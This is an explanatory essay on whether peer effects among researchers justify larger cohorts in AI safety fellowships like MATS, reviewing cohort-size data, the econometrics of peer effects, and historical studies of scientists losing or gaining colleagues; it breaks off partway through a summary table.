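# Do peer effects among researchers justify larger cohorts in short AI safety fellowships?

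## What does a short safety fellowship do, and what would a larger cohort change?

An AI safety fellowship is a short, funded research programme for people who want to work on the risks of advanced AI but are not yet established in the field. Fellows spend about three months on a research project with a senior researcher as their mentor. They usually share an office with their cohort, the other fellows who started the same week. The largest such programme, MATS (originally the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program), has nearly quadrupled the size of its cohorts since 2022.

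One argument for larger cohorts is that fellows make each other more productive. Economists call this a peer effect, meaning a change in one person's output that comes from the presence, ability or behaviour of others at the same level. The argument justifies larger cohorts only if output per fellow rises when a cohort grows from, say, 60 people to 120, which is a much narrower claim than that peers matter.

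### What happens during the three months

Applicants to MATS fill in a general application and take tests or submit work samples, and then mentors rank the people they would like to supervise. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort and about 120 received offers, according to MATS's analysis of its own selection process. Fellows work full time for 10 to 12 weeks, most in Berkeley and some in London. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS offers $6,400 a month, a separate computing budget, and free housing, meals and travel.

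Supervision takes up a small part of a fellow's week. According to MATS's *Summer 2026* page, fellows get at least one hour a week with a mentor, with messages in between; at the Alignment Research Center, one of the host groups, two or three hours is not unusual. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who follows the project and helps when it stalls. Even with seminars and workshops, most of a 40-hour week is unscheduled. The peer argument sounds plausible in large part because, for much of that time, the nearest people are other fellows, who share the office and, as MATS told applicants in January 2026, meals and housing.

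About three-quarters of fellows then do a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, in a MATS office or elsewhere. The extension accounts for roughly 60% of the total time fellows spend in the programme, so much of what MATS provides comes after the full cohort has dispersed.

Other programmes arrange peers differently. LASR Labs, in London, runs for 13 weeks and pays £15,000, and its fellows work in small teams that each take one project from conception to publication (Larkin 2026, *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*). A LASR fellow's closest peers are co-authors, and they would be the same handful of people whether the cohort held 20 or 200. In part-time remote programmes, fellows fit research around a job or a degree and have no shared office. Larkin, citing a roadmap on the forum LessWrong, puts acceptance to these programmes near 20%, compared with 3–10% at the selective full-time ones.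 In exceptional cases, MATS also allows fellows to work 20 hours a week instead of 40 and, if the mentor agrees, to work remotely.

### From 31 fellows to 120

MATS held an initial round in the winter of 2021–22 and its first full-scale programme the following summer, with five weeks online and eight in Berkeley (MATS, *Summer 2022*). The next cohort was almost twice as large (MATS, *Winter 2023*), but the numbers then stayed near 60 for two more rounds, partly because of money. In its retrospective on summer 2023, MATS said it was short of both funding and mentors' time, and the following winter it cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour. MATS estimated that the saving paid for about 18 of that winter's 63 places.

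The MATS cohort jumped to about 90 fellows in summer 2024, according to MATS's *Anish Mudide* page, a profile of a former fellow. The two cohorts of 2024 and early 2025 had 80 to 90 fellows each (MATS, 2025). For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, while MATS expected to take 80. The summer 2025 cohort had 98 fellows, according to MATS's *Summer 2025* page, and MATS planned its largest cohort so far for summer 2026.

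| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | 3.4 |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 or 23 | 3.2 or 2.7 |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | about 40 | about 2.3 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 (planned) | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

(The retrospective for winter 2023–24 has 20 mentors in its summary and 23 in its main text.)

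The number of mentors grew faster than the number of fellows. There were more than four fellows per mentor in 2022 and just over one in 2026, although some mentors take several fellows and others supervise jointly. The 2026 cohort therefore differs from the 2022 cohort in supervision as well as size. If the 2026 fellows turned out to be more productive, we could not tell from headcounts alone whether the additional peers or the change in supervision was responsible.

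MATS ran two cohorts a year until 2026, when it added an autumn programme that ended on 4 December. Its *Autumn 2026* page lists the dates and research areas for that cohort but not the number of participants.

### The case for growth through peers

Suppose a fellow works on a topic that only one in fifty safety researchers cares about, and each of her peers is an independent draw from the field. In a cohort of 30 she has 29 peers, and the chance that at least one of them shares her topic is 1 − 0.98²⁹, or about 44%. In a cohort of 120 it is 1 − 0.98¹¹⁹, or about 91%. Friendliness and good organisation can't make up for the right collaborator being absent from the small cohort. In a 2024 discussion of the size of MATS, under the forum post *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, a commenter likewise cared less about the total number of people than about the probability of finding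 particular collaborators who work in one's exact area.

A larger cohort could also help with everyday research. When code breaks or an experiment gives a baffling result, someone among 120 people has probably met the problem before. Asking them takes a few minutes, while the next mentor meeting may be days away. Fellows also learn from one another what a good result looks like. The best project in a large cohort will tend to be better than the best in a small one, which gives everyone a higher standard to aim for.

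Colleagues can also help morale. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, one former fellow called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and doubted that they would be as committed to a safety career without the people they had met.

The strongest consideration may be that contacts outlast the programme. MATS tells applicants that alumni say connections with peers had the largest impact on them years later. Ryan Kidd, one of its directors, has written that fellows who arrive with safety research experience generally found the programme much better than their alternatives, or critical for finding collaborators or co-founders. Growing a cohort from 30 to 120 people raises the number of possible pairs from 435 to 7,140, about sixteen times as many pairs for four times as many people. If even a small, constant fraction of pairs went on to do something valuable together, growth would bring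 large benefits.

A fellow has the same 10 or 12 weeks in either cohort and can get to know only so many people, so the fraction of pairs who ever have a serious conversation must fall at some point as the cohort grows. The chance of finding a collaborator also levels off. If one researcher in ten shares a fellow's topic, a cohort of 30 already offers a 95% chance of a match, so a larger one can add little. Even for a topic shared by one in fifty, doubling the cohort from 120 to 240 raises the chance only from 91% to 99%. The case for adding fellows is therefore strongest for people with unusual interests in cohorts that are still fairly small.

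### Four things that "peers help" can mean

Another commenter in the same exchange predicted the opposite, writing that the average quality of an intellectual scene attracts people far more than its size does, and that a bigger programme would deter the best candidates. Neither commenter offered data. They were also talking about different things, which is easy to do because "peers help" has at least four meanings.

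A peer effect can mean that a researcher does better with some peers than with none, or better with more of them. It can also mean that she does better when peer quality (her peers' average ability or past output) is higher, or when the same peers work in her building (colocation) rather than far away.

The effects of having a colleague, of that colleague's skill and proximity, and of cohort size are largely separate, as an invented example shows. A fellow who works alone loses ten hours a week to problems she cannot quickly solve. With a competent colleague at the next desk she loses five, and with an exceptional one she loses three. If the competent colleague is in another city, she loses eight because she hesitates to call. If he is at the next desk and a hundred equally competent people also work in the building, she still loses five because she keeps asking him.

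Quadrupling the cohort would not help this fellow, even though studies could correctly find that she benefits greatly from peers. Those studies could compare her working alone with her working beside a colleague, vary the colleague's ability, or vary the distance between them, but none of these comparisons would measure the effect of cohort size.

The fellow with the one-in-fifty topic may get little from a few peers, even brilliant ones, if they all work on something else. She needs more peers, so it would also be a mistake to treat a study that found no benefit from abler peers as an argument against a larger cohort in her case. Enlarging the cohort can even lower its average ability if organisers fill the added places with weaker applicants.

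Programmes' descriptions of themselves need the same careful reading. MATS urges fellows to attend in person because, in its view, so much of the experience comes from daily contact with the cohort. That is a reason to have peers close by, but not a reason to have more of them, since it applied equally well in 2022, when there were 31 fellows.

### The extra fellow's work, and the extra fellow's effect on everyone else

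A programme whose fellows never spoke to each other could still have an excellent reason to grow. Every added fellow does some research, learns how to do more of it, and may stay in the field for decades. What a cohort of N people gains from one more place is

gain = (the new fellow's own output) + (the change in output of the N fellows who were coming anyway).

The peer effect is only the second bracket. For example, a newcomer who produces one unit of research might join 120 fellows who each produce the same amount. If the newcomer has no influence on the others, total output rises by 1 unit. If the newcomer makes each of them 0.1% more productive, it rises by 1.12. If the newcomer makes each of them 0.1% less productive, perhaps by taking up some of a mentor's time, it still rises by 0.88.

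Total output goes up in every one of these cases, including the one in which the newcomer makes the others less productive, so a growing total doesn't show that peers help. MATS counts more than 215 research publications over the past four years, but that number would be expected to rise with the number of fellows even if they had all worked alone. Evidence of a peer effect has to come from comparing output per fellow between groups whose fellows and supervision are otherwise alike.

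The distinction also affects how a programme should grow. When MATS announced its move to three programmes a year, it said the aim was to "expand capacity for AI safety research and talent development". That reason depends on the added fellows' own work, and a third cohort serves it well by training more people without making any one cohort larger. An organisation with only this aim could run three cohorts of 40 as readily as one of 120, apart from the savings from doing admissions and hiring staff once instead of three times. An organisation that believes fellows gain from having more peers around them has a reason to prefer the single cohort.

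## Why is it hard to tell whether peers make researchers productive?

Researchers with productive colleagues tend to be productive themselves. This could be because colleagues help one another, but the same pattern could appear even if they never spoke. Economists have worked for decades to tell these cases apart, but their standard tools are much better suited to studying the quality of peers than the number of peers.

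### Why colleagues' output rises and falls together

In a hypothetical fellowship with two offices, fellows in the north office write an average of four papers each, and those in the south office write two.

The northern fellows may already have been better researchers when they arrived. Able people like to work with other able people, so if the strongest applicants all ask for the same office, it will produce more papers even if nobody there learns anything from anyone else. Similar sorting arises even in professional golf, where tournaments draw playing partners at random, but only within categories based on past results. When Guryan, Kroft and Notowidigdo (2007) ignored those categories in *Peer Effects in the Workplace*, they found that golfers whose partners were one stroke better were themselves 0.159 strokes better. The partners can't have caused this, because ability was measured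 from earlier seasons. The correlation disappeared when the economists compared players within the same tournament and category.

Colleagues also share circumstances. If the south office's computing cluster fails for three weeks, every fellow there will have low output, and so will her peers. A good mentor who supervises several people in one office raises all of their output. Such correlations are very common. One well-known study found that obesity clusters among friends and suggested that it spreads between them. Angrist (2014) recounts in *The perils of peer effects* that other researchers then found that friends also resemble each other in acne, headaches and height, even though having tall friends doesn't make anyone taller.

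Finally, influence can run both ways. If two fellows at neighbouring desks both start writing faster in week six, one may have spurred on the other, or each may have influenced the other. The same difficulty arises with a whole office, because the average output that supposedly influences each fellow is calculated from those same fellows' output. Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, named this the reflection problem. In a later lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, Manski (2006) compared it to watching a person and a mirror image move together. Someone who knew nothing about optics couldn't tell whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or something else moves both, and watching for longer wouldn't help.

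### The linear-in-means model

Most studies of peer effects start from some version of this equation, which economists call the linear-in-means model:

yᵢ = α + γxᵢ + δx̄₋ᵢ + βȳ₋ᵢ + εᵢ

- yᵢ is the output of researcher i, such as the number of papers she writes this year.
- xᵢ is a trait she had before she met her peers, such as the number of papers she had already written. A study can include several traits.
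- x̄₋ᵢ is the average of that trait among her peers, leaving her out.
- ȳ₋ᵢ is her peers' average output this year, again leaving her out.
- α is the base level of output, which can differ from one programme or year to another.
- γ is the effect of her own trait.
- δ is the effect of her peers' traits, called the contextual or exogenous effect.
- β is the effect of her peers' current output, called the endogenous effect.
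- εᵢ is everything else, including luck and broken computers.

Suppose a fellow wrote two papers before the programme, and her peers wrote three each before it and are writing 3.5 each this year. If α = 1, γ = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the model predicts that she will write 1 + (0.5 × 2) + (0.1 × 3) + (0.2 × 3.5) = 3 papers.

The reflection problem is easiest to see in a large group, where leaving out one person barely changes the average. Averaging the equation over everyone gives ȳ = [α + (γ + δ)x̄]/(1 − β). Peers' average output is therefore fully determined by their average traits, and substituting it back into the equation gives

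yᵢ = α/(1 − β) + γxᵢ + [(δ + βγ)/(1 − β)]x̄ + εᵢ

The data can reveal the whole coefficient in square brackets, which is 0.25 in this example, but not how it divides between β and δ. Quite different accounts of how peers matter fit equally well:

| Account | α | δ | β | Predicted papers | Gain per fellow from a workshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only peers' traits matter | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 3 | 0.4 |
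| Both matter | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Only peers' output matters | 0.83 | 0 | 0.33 | 3 | 0.6 |

The last column is for a hypothetical workshop that directly adds 0.4 papers to each fellow's output. If fellows respond to one another's output, the gain spreads from person to person and grows by a factor of 1/(1 − β), which economists call the social multiplier. An organiser who only wants to know whether to admit people with better records can use the combined figure of 0.25, provided that sorting and shared circumstances didn't produce it. But she needs to know β to predict the workshop's effect.

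Anyone estimating peer effects also has to know who each fellow's peers are, and Manski showed that researchers can't infer this from behaviour alone. A fellow's peers might be the 120 people in her cohort, the six at nearby tables or the two who share her mentor, and each choice gives different averages to use in the estimate.

### The number of peers is missing

The equation includes only averages, so the fellow in the example has an expected output of three papers whether she has five peers or 119. An estimate of β or δ measures the effect of having better or more productive peers, but doesn't directly measure the effect of having more of them. Most published estimates therefore concern peer quality. If enlarging the cohort lowered x̄, a positive δ would even be a reason not to enlarge it.

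Economists can add group size to the equation as a separate term, but many have had no reason to, and some keep it constant on purpose. *Exclusion Bias and the Estimation of Peer Effects* (Caeyers and Fafchamps, 2023) limits its data to golfers in groups of three and schoolchildren in pairs. It also describes methods that rely on groups of different sizes, but these use the differences to help estimate β, not to test whether people in larger groups do better.

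### Peer effects that come from arithmetic

Angrist argues that many estimated peer effects would appear even if people had no influence on one another. His simplest case is a regression (a fitted straight line) of each person's outcome on the average for her group, herself included. Suppose two fellows in one office write 1 and 3 papers, and two in another write 5 and 7. The office averages are 2 and 6. Fellows in the second office write 4 more papers on average, and their office average is also 4 higher, so the slope is exactly 1. If the fellows with 1 and 5 papers shared one office and those with 3 and 7 shared the other, the slope would still be 1, as it would for any grouping in which the averages differ.

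Leaving each person out of her group's average removes this identity, but the estimate may still reflect only clustering in output. For pairs of colleagues who don't influence each other, the slope from regressing one's output on the other's equals the share of variation in output that comes from differences between pairs. If a quarter of the variation comes from differences between labs, the apparent peer effect is 0.25.

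Angrist illustrated the danger with 1,589 first-year students at Dartmouth College, which assigns roommates at random after taking a few preferences into account. A student's grades were 0.111 points higher for each extra point in the roommate's grades. But roommates earn those grades while living together, so a noisy corridor could lower both. Scores on the SAT, an admissions test, avoid this problem because students take it before college. An extra 100 points on a student's own SAT was associated with grades 0.109 points higher, while the same increase in the roommate's score was associated with a change of −0.003, with a standard error of 0.010. A benefit much larger than 0.02 points is therefore unlikely.

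Perhaps roommates influence each other through habits that the SAT doesn't measure. Bruce Sacerdote, who first studied these students, took the correlation between roommates' grades as support for peer effects. Angrist replies that, in practice, anyone who wants to arrange students into better groups has to use information from before they arrive. Fellowship organizers have the same constraint, since they know applicants' test results and past papers but not how hard they will work during the program.

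Imprecise measurement can also create the appearance of a peer effect. Suppose admissions tests measure ability with some error, and organisers group fellows by ability. A fellow with a mediocre score in a group of high scorers probably scored below her true ability. The group's average score then helps to predict her output, even if her peers don't affect it, because the average contains information about her ability. Angrist demonstrated this with data on 729,695 American men. Each extra year of average schooling in a man's state was associated with wages about 2.9% higher, after allowing for his own schooling. When Angrist added random errors to the data on individual schooling, the association rose to 4.6%.

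Angrist also describes a case in which researchers acted on such estimates. At the United States Air Force Academy, weaker students appeared to benefit from classmates with high verbal scores. Researchers then formed new groups to make use of this effect, but average grades didn't improve, and the weaker students seemed to do slightly worse. The researchers thought that students had split into cliques within the new groups, while Angrist suspects that the original estimates were partly due to chance.

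### Nobody can be her own peer

Another arithmetical problem makes peer effects look too small. Suppose four fellows with abilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are paired at random.

| Own ability | Possible partners | Average ability of possible partners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 4 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 2.00 |

When partners are drawn at random, the best fellow gets the weakest partner on average, because she can't be paired with herself. In a pool of four, a fellow who is one point more able than another can expect a partner who is a third of a point less able. The difference falls to a fifth of a point with six fellows and to less than a hundredth with 120. This distortion, called exclusion bias, matters most when organisers draw groups from a small pool, such as the six fellows working on one research topic.

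Guryan and colleagues measured the consequences by repeatedly simulating pools of 39 to 51 golfers and dividing them at random into groups of three. The usual check for random assignment should raise a false alarm 5% of the time, but it did so more than 18% of the time. The average correlation between players' abilities and their partners' was −0.046. With pools about ten times as large, the false alarm rate fell to 5.4%.

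The bias also affects estimates of peer effects. Able researchers get slightly weaker peers and still do well, so weak peers look better for output than they are. Guryan and colleagues correct for this by controlling for the average ability of everyone else in the pool, which works only if the pools differ in size. Caeyers and Fafchamps extended the correction to the effect of peers' current performance and found a positive effect among golfers, where the original study had found no effect. But their method assumes that the three players in a group share no luck that other groups don't, which is open to doubt because golfers who play together at the same hour also face the same wind.

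### What random assignment repairs

A lottery prevents able people from choosing one another, which removes the most serious objection to comparing groups. But members of a group may still share a mentor or a noisy room once the programme starts. The most trustworthy estimates therefore use traits that peers had before the lottery, which shared conditions can't change. These estimates give the combined effect of peer quality but don't separate β from δ. They also can't isolate the effect of ability, because a peer with more papers may be older or better connected, and the lottery doesn't randomise these traits separately.

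A fair lottery can also produce groups that are too similar to compare. Suppose ability in a cohort of 120 has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 10 points. If organisers randomly divide the cohort into pods of four, the pods' average abilities will have a standard deviation of about 5 points. If they divide it into halves of 60, that falls to about 1 point, which makes the effect of better peers very hard to detect. If all the groups are the same size, even a perfect lottery can't show whether group size matters.

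When researchers can't assign peers by lottery, they look for a natural experiment, an event outside their subjects' control that changes who works with whom. Suppose visa delays keep 30 of 120 fellows away for the first month. The 90 who arrive on time have fewer peers than planned, and they didn't choose this. We measure the output of only these 90, which fits Angrist's recommendation to keep the people being studied separate from the peers whose presence changes. But the 90 also get more of their mentors' time, which may make up for the missing peers.

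In Angrist's reading, studies with this separation have mostly found little evidence of peer effects. His examples include families who received vouchers to move to less poor neighbourhoods and pupils whose schools took in children bused from elsewhere. These studies are a good reason to distrust large estimates from weaker designs, but they are a weak basis for predicting peer effects among researchers who choose their own problems and can ask each other for help.

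### A test that doesn't assume a straight line

The linear model can also miss real peer effects. Suppose fellows do best with peers slightly ahead of them, and worse with peers far behind or far ahead. A straight line fitted to such data could be flat, so a researcher would report no effect.

*A Nonparametric Test for Cross-Unit Spillovers* (Comola, Comunello and Gupta, August 2026) presents a test meant to catch such cases. It replaces the terms δx̄₋ᵢ and βȳ₋ᵢ with unknown functions that can take almost any smooth shape, and tests whether they are all zero. The researcher first fits an ordinary regression that explains output by a person's own traits, as if peers had no influence. She then uses a flexible set of curves to check whether the regression's errors vary with peers' traits, with peers' outcomes, or with both together. If any of these three checks gives a significant result, she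 concludes that people affect one another.

Unlike an estimate of the linear model, the test gives only a yes or no, with no figure for β or δ and no indication of whether peers help or harm. With many thousands of observations, even a tiny influence can produce a yes. The test also doesn't solve the problem of sorting, because it requires that, after controlling for observed factors, who is grouped with whom be unrelated to unobserved causes of output.

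The combined rule could also raise false alarms as much as 15% of the time if each of the three versions does so 5% of the time. Comola and colleagues simulated only the version that tests traits and outcomes together, and its false-alarm rate ranged from about 2% to 11%. Still, the test doesn't always find peer effects. Among white students at the University of Cape Town, it detected no effect on average grades from having a roommate of another race, which matches an earlier study.

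The test could in principle be used to study cohort size, because the number of peers can be one of the traits it examines. A straight line poorly describes a benefit that levels off as a cohort grows. But to learn about size alone, a researcher would have to test it separately from peer quality. Comola and colleagues' retest of French economists combined the number of colleagues with their average output, so we can't tell from its positive result which of the two mattered.

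## What happens to scientists when colleagues leave or arrive?

In April 1933, the Nazi government passed a law that expelled Jews and people it considered politically unreliable from the German civil service. Most professors were civil servants, and about 15% of Germany's university researchers lost their posts within two years. Those who stayed had fewer colleagues, for reasons unrelated to how their own research was going.

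Economists have used this purge and a few later events to measure how much scientists depend on one another. In those later events, eminent biologists died suddenly, Soviet mathematicians emigrated when the borders opened, and a French contest sent new professors to universities they had little say in choosing.

### Physicists, chemists and mathematicians after 1933

Waldinger (2012), *Peer effects in science*, examines whether scientists who lost colleagues in the purge went on to publish less. An earlier version, Waldinger (2009), *Peer Effects in Science*, reports that the government dismissed 13.6% of physicists, 13.1% of chemists and 18.3% of mathematicians in 1933 and 1934. Those dismissed included Albert Einstein and John von Neumann, and many of the others also had unusually strong records.

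Waldinger used university calendars to list every physicist, chemist and mathematician at all 33 German universities from 1925 to 1938, and counted their papers in the leading journals. Some departments lost more than half of their members, while others, sometimes at the same university, lost nobody. If scientists depend on colleagues in their department, those who stayed in the depleted departments should have fallen behind those in departments that lost nobody. Universities couldn't fill most of the vacancies quickly, so this effect had about five years to appear.

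The purge also lets us separate the number of peers from their quality. A department that lost three average chemists became smaller but no worse, while one that lost a single Nobel laureate became worse but hardly smaller. Onozuka (小野塚 2012), in *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果*, a review in a Japanese labour journal, sets out the equation that Waldinger estimated:

papers = β₁ + β₂ × (peer quality) + β₃ × (number of peers) + (effects of age, year and person) + ε

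Peer quality is the average number of papers a year that a scientist's colleagues wrote over the whole period, so it changes only when people join or leave. Waldinger used person effects to compare each scientist with himself at other times. To exclude changes caused by people choosing to move, he used instrumental variables, keeping only the changes in peer number and quality that the dismissals predict. The case for larger cohorts depends on β₃.

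The next table gives Waldinger's estimates, in papers per scientist per year, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors in Onozuka's review.

| Subject | Effect of one more colleague | Effect of colleagues averaging one more paper a year |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 0.035 (−0.032 to 0.102) | −0.054 (−0.123 to 0.015) |
| Chemistry | 0.019 (−0.001 to 0.039) | −0.010 (−0.039 to 0.019) |
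| Mathematics | 0.032 (−0.019 to 0.083) | −0.022 (−0.073 to 0.029) |

Every confidence interval includes zero. Waldinger concluded that there was no evidence of local peer effects, and that even very good scientists didn't make their local colleagues more productive. He also found no significant effect when he counted only colleagues in the same specialty, such as the other theoretical physicists in a department.

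### What the German figures rule out

The intervals for peer quality are narrow enough to rule out large effects. Even at the upper end, a mathematician whose colleagues each start writing one more paper a year would write 0.029 more papers a year, or one extra paper in 34 years.

The estimates for the number of peers allow for much larger effects. Ten more colleagues could add up to 0.39 papers a year to each chemist's output, and up to one paper to each physicist's. All three estimates are positive. If we average them, giving more weight to the more precise ones, one extra colleague adds 0.022 papers a year to a scientist's output, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.039.

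This rough calculation assumes that a colleague adds the same number of papers in all three subjects. When Waldinger weighted papers by their citations, the estimates became too imprecise to support or contradict it. In physics, the interval for one more colleague runs from −1.03 to 1.06. Scientists who stayed may also have had to take over their former colleagues' teaching, which would lower their output without any peer effect. The figure can't hold for large groups, since 60 more fellows at 0.022 papers each would raise each person's output by 1.3 papers a year. Still, Waldinger's study is much better evidence against an effect of peer quality than against an effect of the number of peers.

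Waldinger checked several other ways the purge could have distorted the comparison. In the 2009 version, he reports that dismissals were unrelated to changes in career incentives or to the number of ardent Nazis in a department, and that changes in funding are unlikely to explain the result. Onozuka points out that the study doesn't cover long-run effects and that nobody knows how much the colleagues in these departments talked to one another.

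### How a department can decline without peer effects

In later work on the same dismissals, Waldinger found that departments suffered lasting losses in output, and that those that lost outstanding scientists recruited weaker ones for a long time afterwards. This is consistent with his earlier result, because a department's output can fall even if none of its remaining members becomes less productive.

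A department's output per person can fall after it loses its best scientists even if the peer effect is zero. Suppose a department has ten scientists. Eight write one paper a year each and two stars write four each, for a total of 16. The government dismisses the stars, and the other eight remain as productive as before. If the department could hire two equally good replacements, it would soon be back at 16. But good scientists like to work near other good scientists, so with the stars gone, only ordinary candidates apply, who write one paper a year each. After hiring two of them, the department produces ten papers a year, or 1.0 per person, down from 1.6.

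The reverse could happen in a fellowship. If an excellent cohort makes the programme famous and stronger people apply the next year, output per fellow will rise even if fellows never help each other. An organiser might mistake this for a peer effect and enlarge the cohort, although the rise came from the programme's reputation for selectivity.

### Losing a coauthor

Waldinger's drafts contain a second, often-quoted result. Waldinger (2008), in *Peer Effects in Science*, reported that losing a coauthor of average quality reduced an average scientist's output by 12.5% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry (about 13% and 16.5% in the 2009 version). Mathematicians wrote too few joint papers for a similar estimate. The abstract of the 2012 article mentions only local peers, and Onozuka's summary of the article has no estimate for coauthors, so these percentages rest on the drafts.

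Losing a coauthor ends joint papers, which alone would lower the remaining scientist's paper count. In the drafts, Waldinger therefore looked at papers written without the dismissed person, and found that these also declined after the loss of a high-quality coauthor. The overall losses were confined to scientists who had published with the dismissed person in the previous four years.

Better evidence on coauthors comes from American medical schools. In *Superstar Extinction* (2008, published in a journal in 2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang started with 10,349 elite life scientists, roughly the top 5% of their profession. They found 248 who had died by the age of 67 while still active in research, and excluded 136 whose colleagues could have anticipated the death. On average, the remaining 112 had died at 57, published 139 papers and had 47 coauthors in the data.

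For each coauthor, the economists looked for a scientist at a similar career stage, with a similar publication history, who had worked with a star who was still alive. They then compared how the two scientists' output changed after the death. Coauthors of the dead stars published 5 to 8% less, after adjusting for quality, and their output didn't recover.

Azoulay and colleagues tested several explanations for the coauthors' losses and concluded that the star had been an irreplaceable source of ideas. They also concluded that the benefits had spread within a topic, with physical and social distance mattering less. Coauthors who worked on topics close to the star's lost more than those who worked on distant ones, and, as Waldinger notes, coauthors in the same place as the star didn't lose more than those elsewhere. If coauthors had suffered because they lost help with unfinished projects, close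 and recent collaborators should have lost much more than others, but the difference was small and statistically insignificant. If they had suffered because they lost the star's help in getting funding, the losses should have been greatest when the star had strong connections to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, but they weren't.

Both studies found that losing a coauthor hurts, but their results differ for old collaborations. Losing a coauthor from an old collaboration made no difference in Germany, but in the United States it seems to have mattered almost as much as losing a recent one. Borjas and Doran also found that losing coauthors hurts, in a study of mathematicians in the former Soviet Union after about 10% of them emigrated. Among mathematicians with very good coauthors, output fell by 8% for every 10% of their collaborators who left.

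*Peer Effects in Academic Research* (Bosquet, Combes and colleagues, 2020) describes a patent study by Jaravel, Petkova and Bell in which people's deaths affected their surviving collaborators even when the people who died had not been stars. The deaths had no effect on coworkers who hadn't collaborated with the person who died, or on collaborators of collaborators.

Studies that don't use an arrival or departure are much harder to interpret. Zhang and Yang (2024), in *Networks and Productivity*, mapped joint papers among 1,671 economists at leading American departments and found peer effects before the pandemic but not during it. They counted two economists as peers in any year they published together. A joint paper adds to both economists' totals, so some correlation between those totals is inevitable.

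### Colleagues in the same field

In France, economists who wanted to become full professors at public universities used to enter a national contest. A jury ranked the winners, who chose among the open posts in order of rank, and universities could not refuse a winner. The last ten to choose had to take what was left, so luck partly determined the fields in which a department gained a productive colleague.

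Bosquet and colleagues combined data on seven of these contests with the publications of 4,209 economists in 83 departments between 1990 and 2007. They divided credit for each joint paper among its authors and measured output as an average over the following three years. Where winners went depended mainly on the distance from their previous university, and the quality of the new department made no clear difference.

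When Bosquet and colleagues treated the whole department as a person's peers, they found no effect of peers' average output. The estimate for total output was 0.055, with an interval from −0.46 to 0.57, which is too wide to exclude a large effect. When they looked at a person's output in each field separately, the estimated effect of the department's overall productivity was close to zero and much more precise.

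The result changed when Bosquet and colleagues also measured peers' output in the same field. In an ordinary regression, an average of one more paper per colleague in a field was associated with 0.688 more papers in that field by the economist. The figure in the published 2022 article, as reproduced by Comola and colleagues, is slightly lower, at 0.623. The working paper's estimate falls to 0.304, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.54, when it uses only the arrival of the last ten winners. It falls further, to 0.175, if colleagues' productivity is based only on papers they had already published. About half of the 0.304 comes from papers written with coauthors outside the group of local peers, so the benefit doesn't come only from colleagues writing papers together. Only men appeared to benefit, and Bosquet and colleagues couldn't tell why.

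The effect of 0.3 papers is for an increase of one paper a year in colleagues' average output in the same field. That is a large increase, since the economists in the sample wrote only about 0.28 papers a year across all 18 fields. Suppose a newcomer who writes one paper a year in labour economics joins a department of 68 people. Her arrival raises the department's average in that field by about 0.014 papers, and each colleague's expected output by about 0.004. Across the department, that adds roughly 0.3 papers a year to the one she writes herself.

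A newcomer who matches the department's average output in each field leaves those averages unchanged, so the same model predicts no gain. Any benefit from adding an average colleague has to appear in the separate term for the number of peers, on which the French evidence is mixed. When Bosquet and colleagues added up output across fields, 68 more colleagues were associated with 0.092 more papers per economist, with an interval from just below zero to 0.18. The estimate was 0.140, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.23, when they compared each economist only with herself in the same department. But when they split output by field, the estimate for the full sample was almost exactly zero. The contest doesn't settle whether more peers raise output, because Bosquet and colleagues used it to isolate changes in peers' productivity, not in their number, and a department may grow because it is already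 doing well.

In August 2026, Comola and colleagues applied their new test for peer influence to the same economists. The test rejected the hypothesis of no peer influence in all six versions of the analysis, including the two in which Bosquet and colleagues had found no department-wide effect. This is a reason not to treat that null result as final. But the test can't show whether peers helped or harmed. Sorting could also account for part of the result, because the retest builds on the ordinary regressions rather than on the arrival of low-ranked winners.

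### When peers are rivals

Sharing a topic can also make researchers worse off. Borjas and Doran distinguished three kinds of peers among the Soviet mathematicians: people at the same institution, people working on the same topics, and coauthors. Mathematicians of Jewish descent were more likely to emigrate because they had faced persistent discrimination. Borjas and Doran therefore used the share of Jewish names among each mathematician's peers to predict how many would leave. This made it less likely that the loss of peers reflected a decline in the mathematician's own career.

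Losing colleagues at the same institution had no real effect on the output of mathematicians who stayed. But when the share of mathematicians working on the same topic who emigrated rose by 10 percentage points, those who stayed published about 7% more papers a year. Borjas and Doran attribute this increase to competition for scarce resources. In an earlier study, they found that the arrival of Soviet mathematicians reduced the output of Americans working on the same topics. According to Bosquet and colleagues, total output did not change, as we would expect if newcomers were competing with others for a fixed number of places.

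French economists may have escaped this competition because they already held permanent posts when the newcomer arrived. She was also close enough to read their drafts. Soviet mathematicians who worked on the same topic could be thousands of kilometres apart and might never help one another, but they still competed for the same jobs and journal pages. Fellows share features of both groups, since two people working on the same topic can debug each other's experiments and later apply for the same job.

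An outstanding scientist can also discourage others from entering a field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied research topics after the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists. Former collaborators published less on the star's topics, while people who had never worked with the star published markedly more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Most of these newcomers came from other fields. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had used money or editorial power to keep them out. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the star.

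### Do collaborators matter while neighbours do not?

The main studies only partly support the conclusion that close collaborators and people with the same interests matter, while people who merely work nearby do not.

| Study | People nearby | People on the same topic | Coauthors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waldinger, Germany | No significant effect | No significant effect within a department | Losses of 12.5–16.5%, in drafts only |
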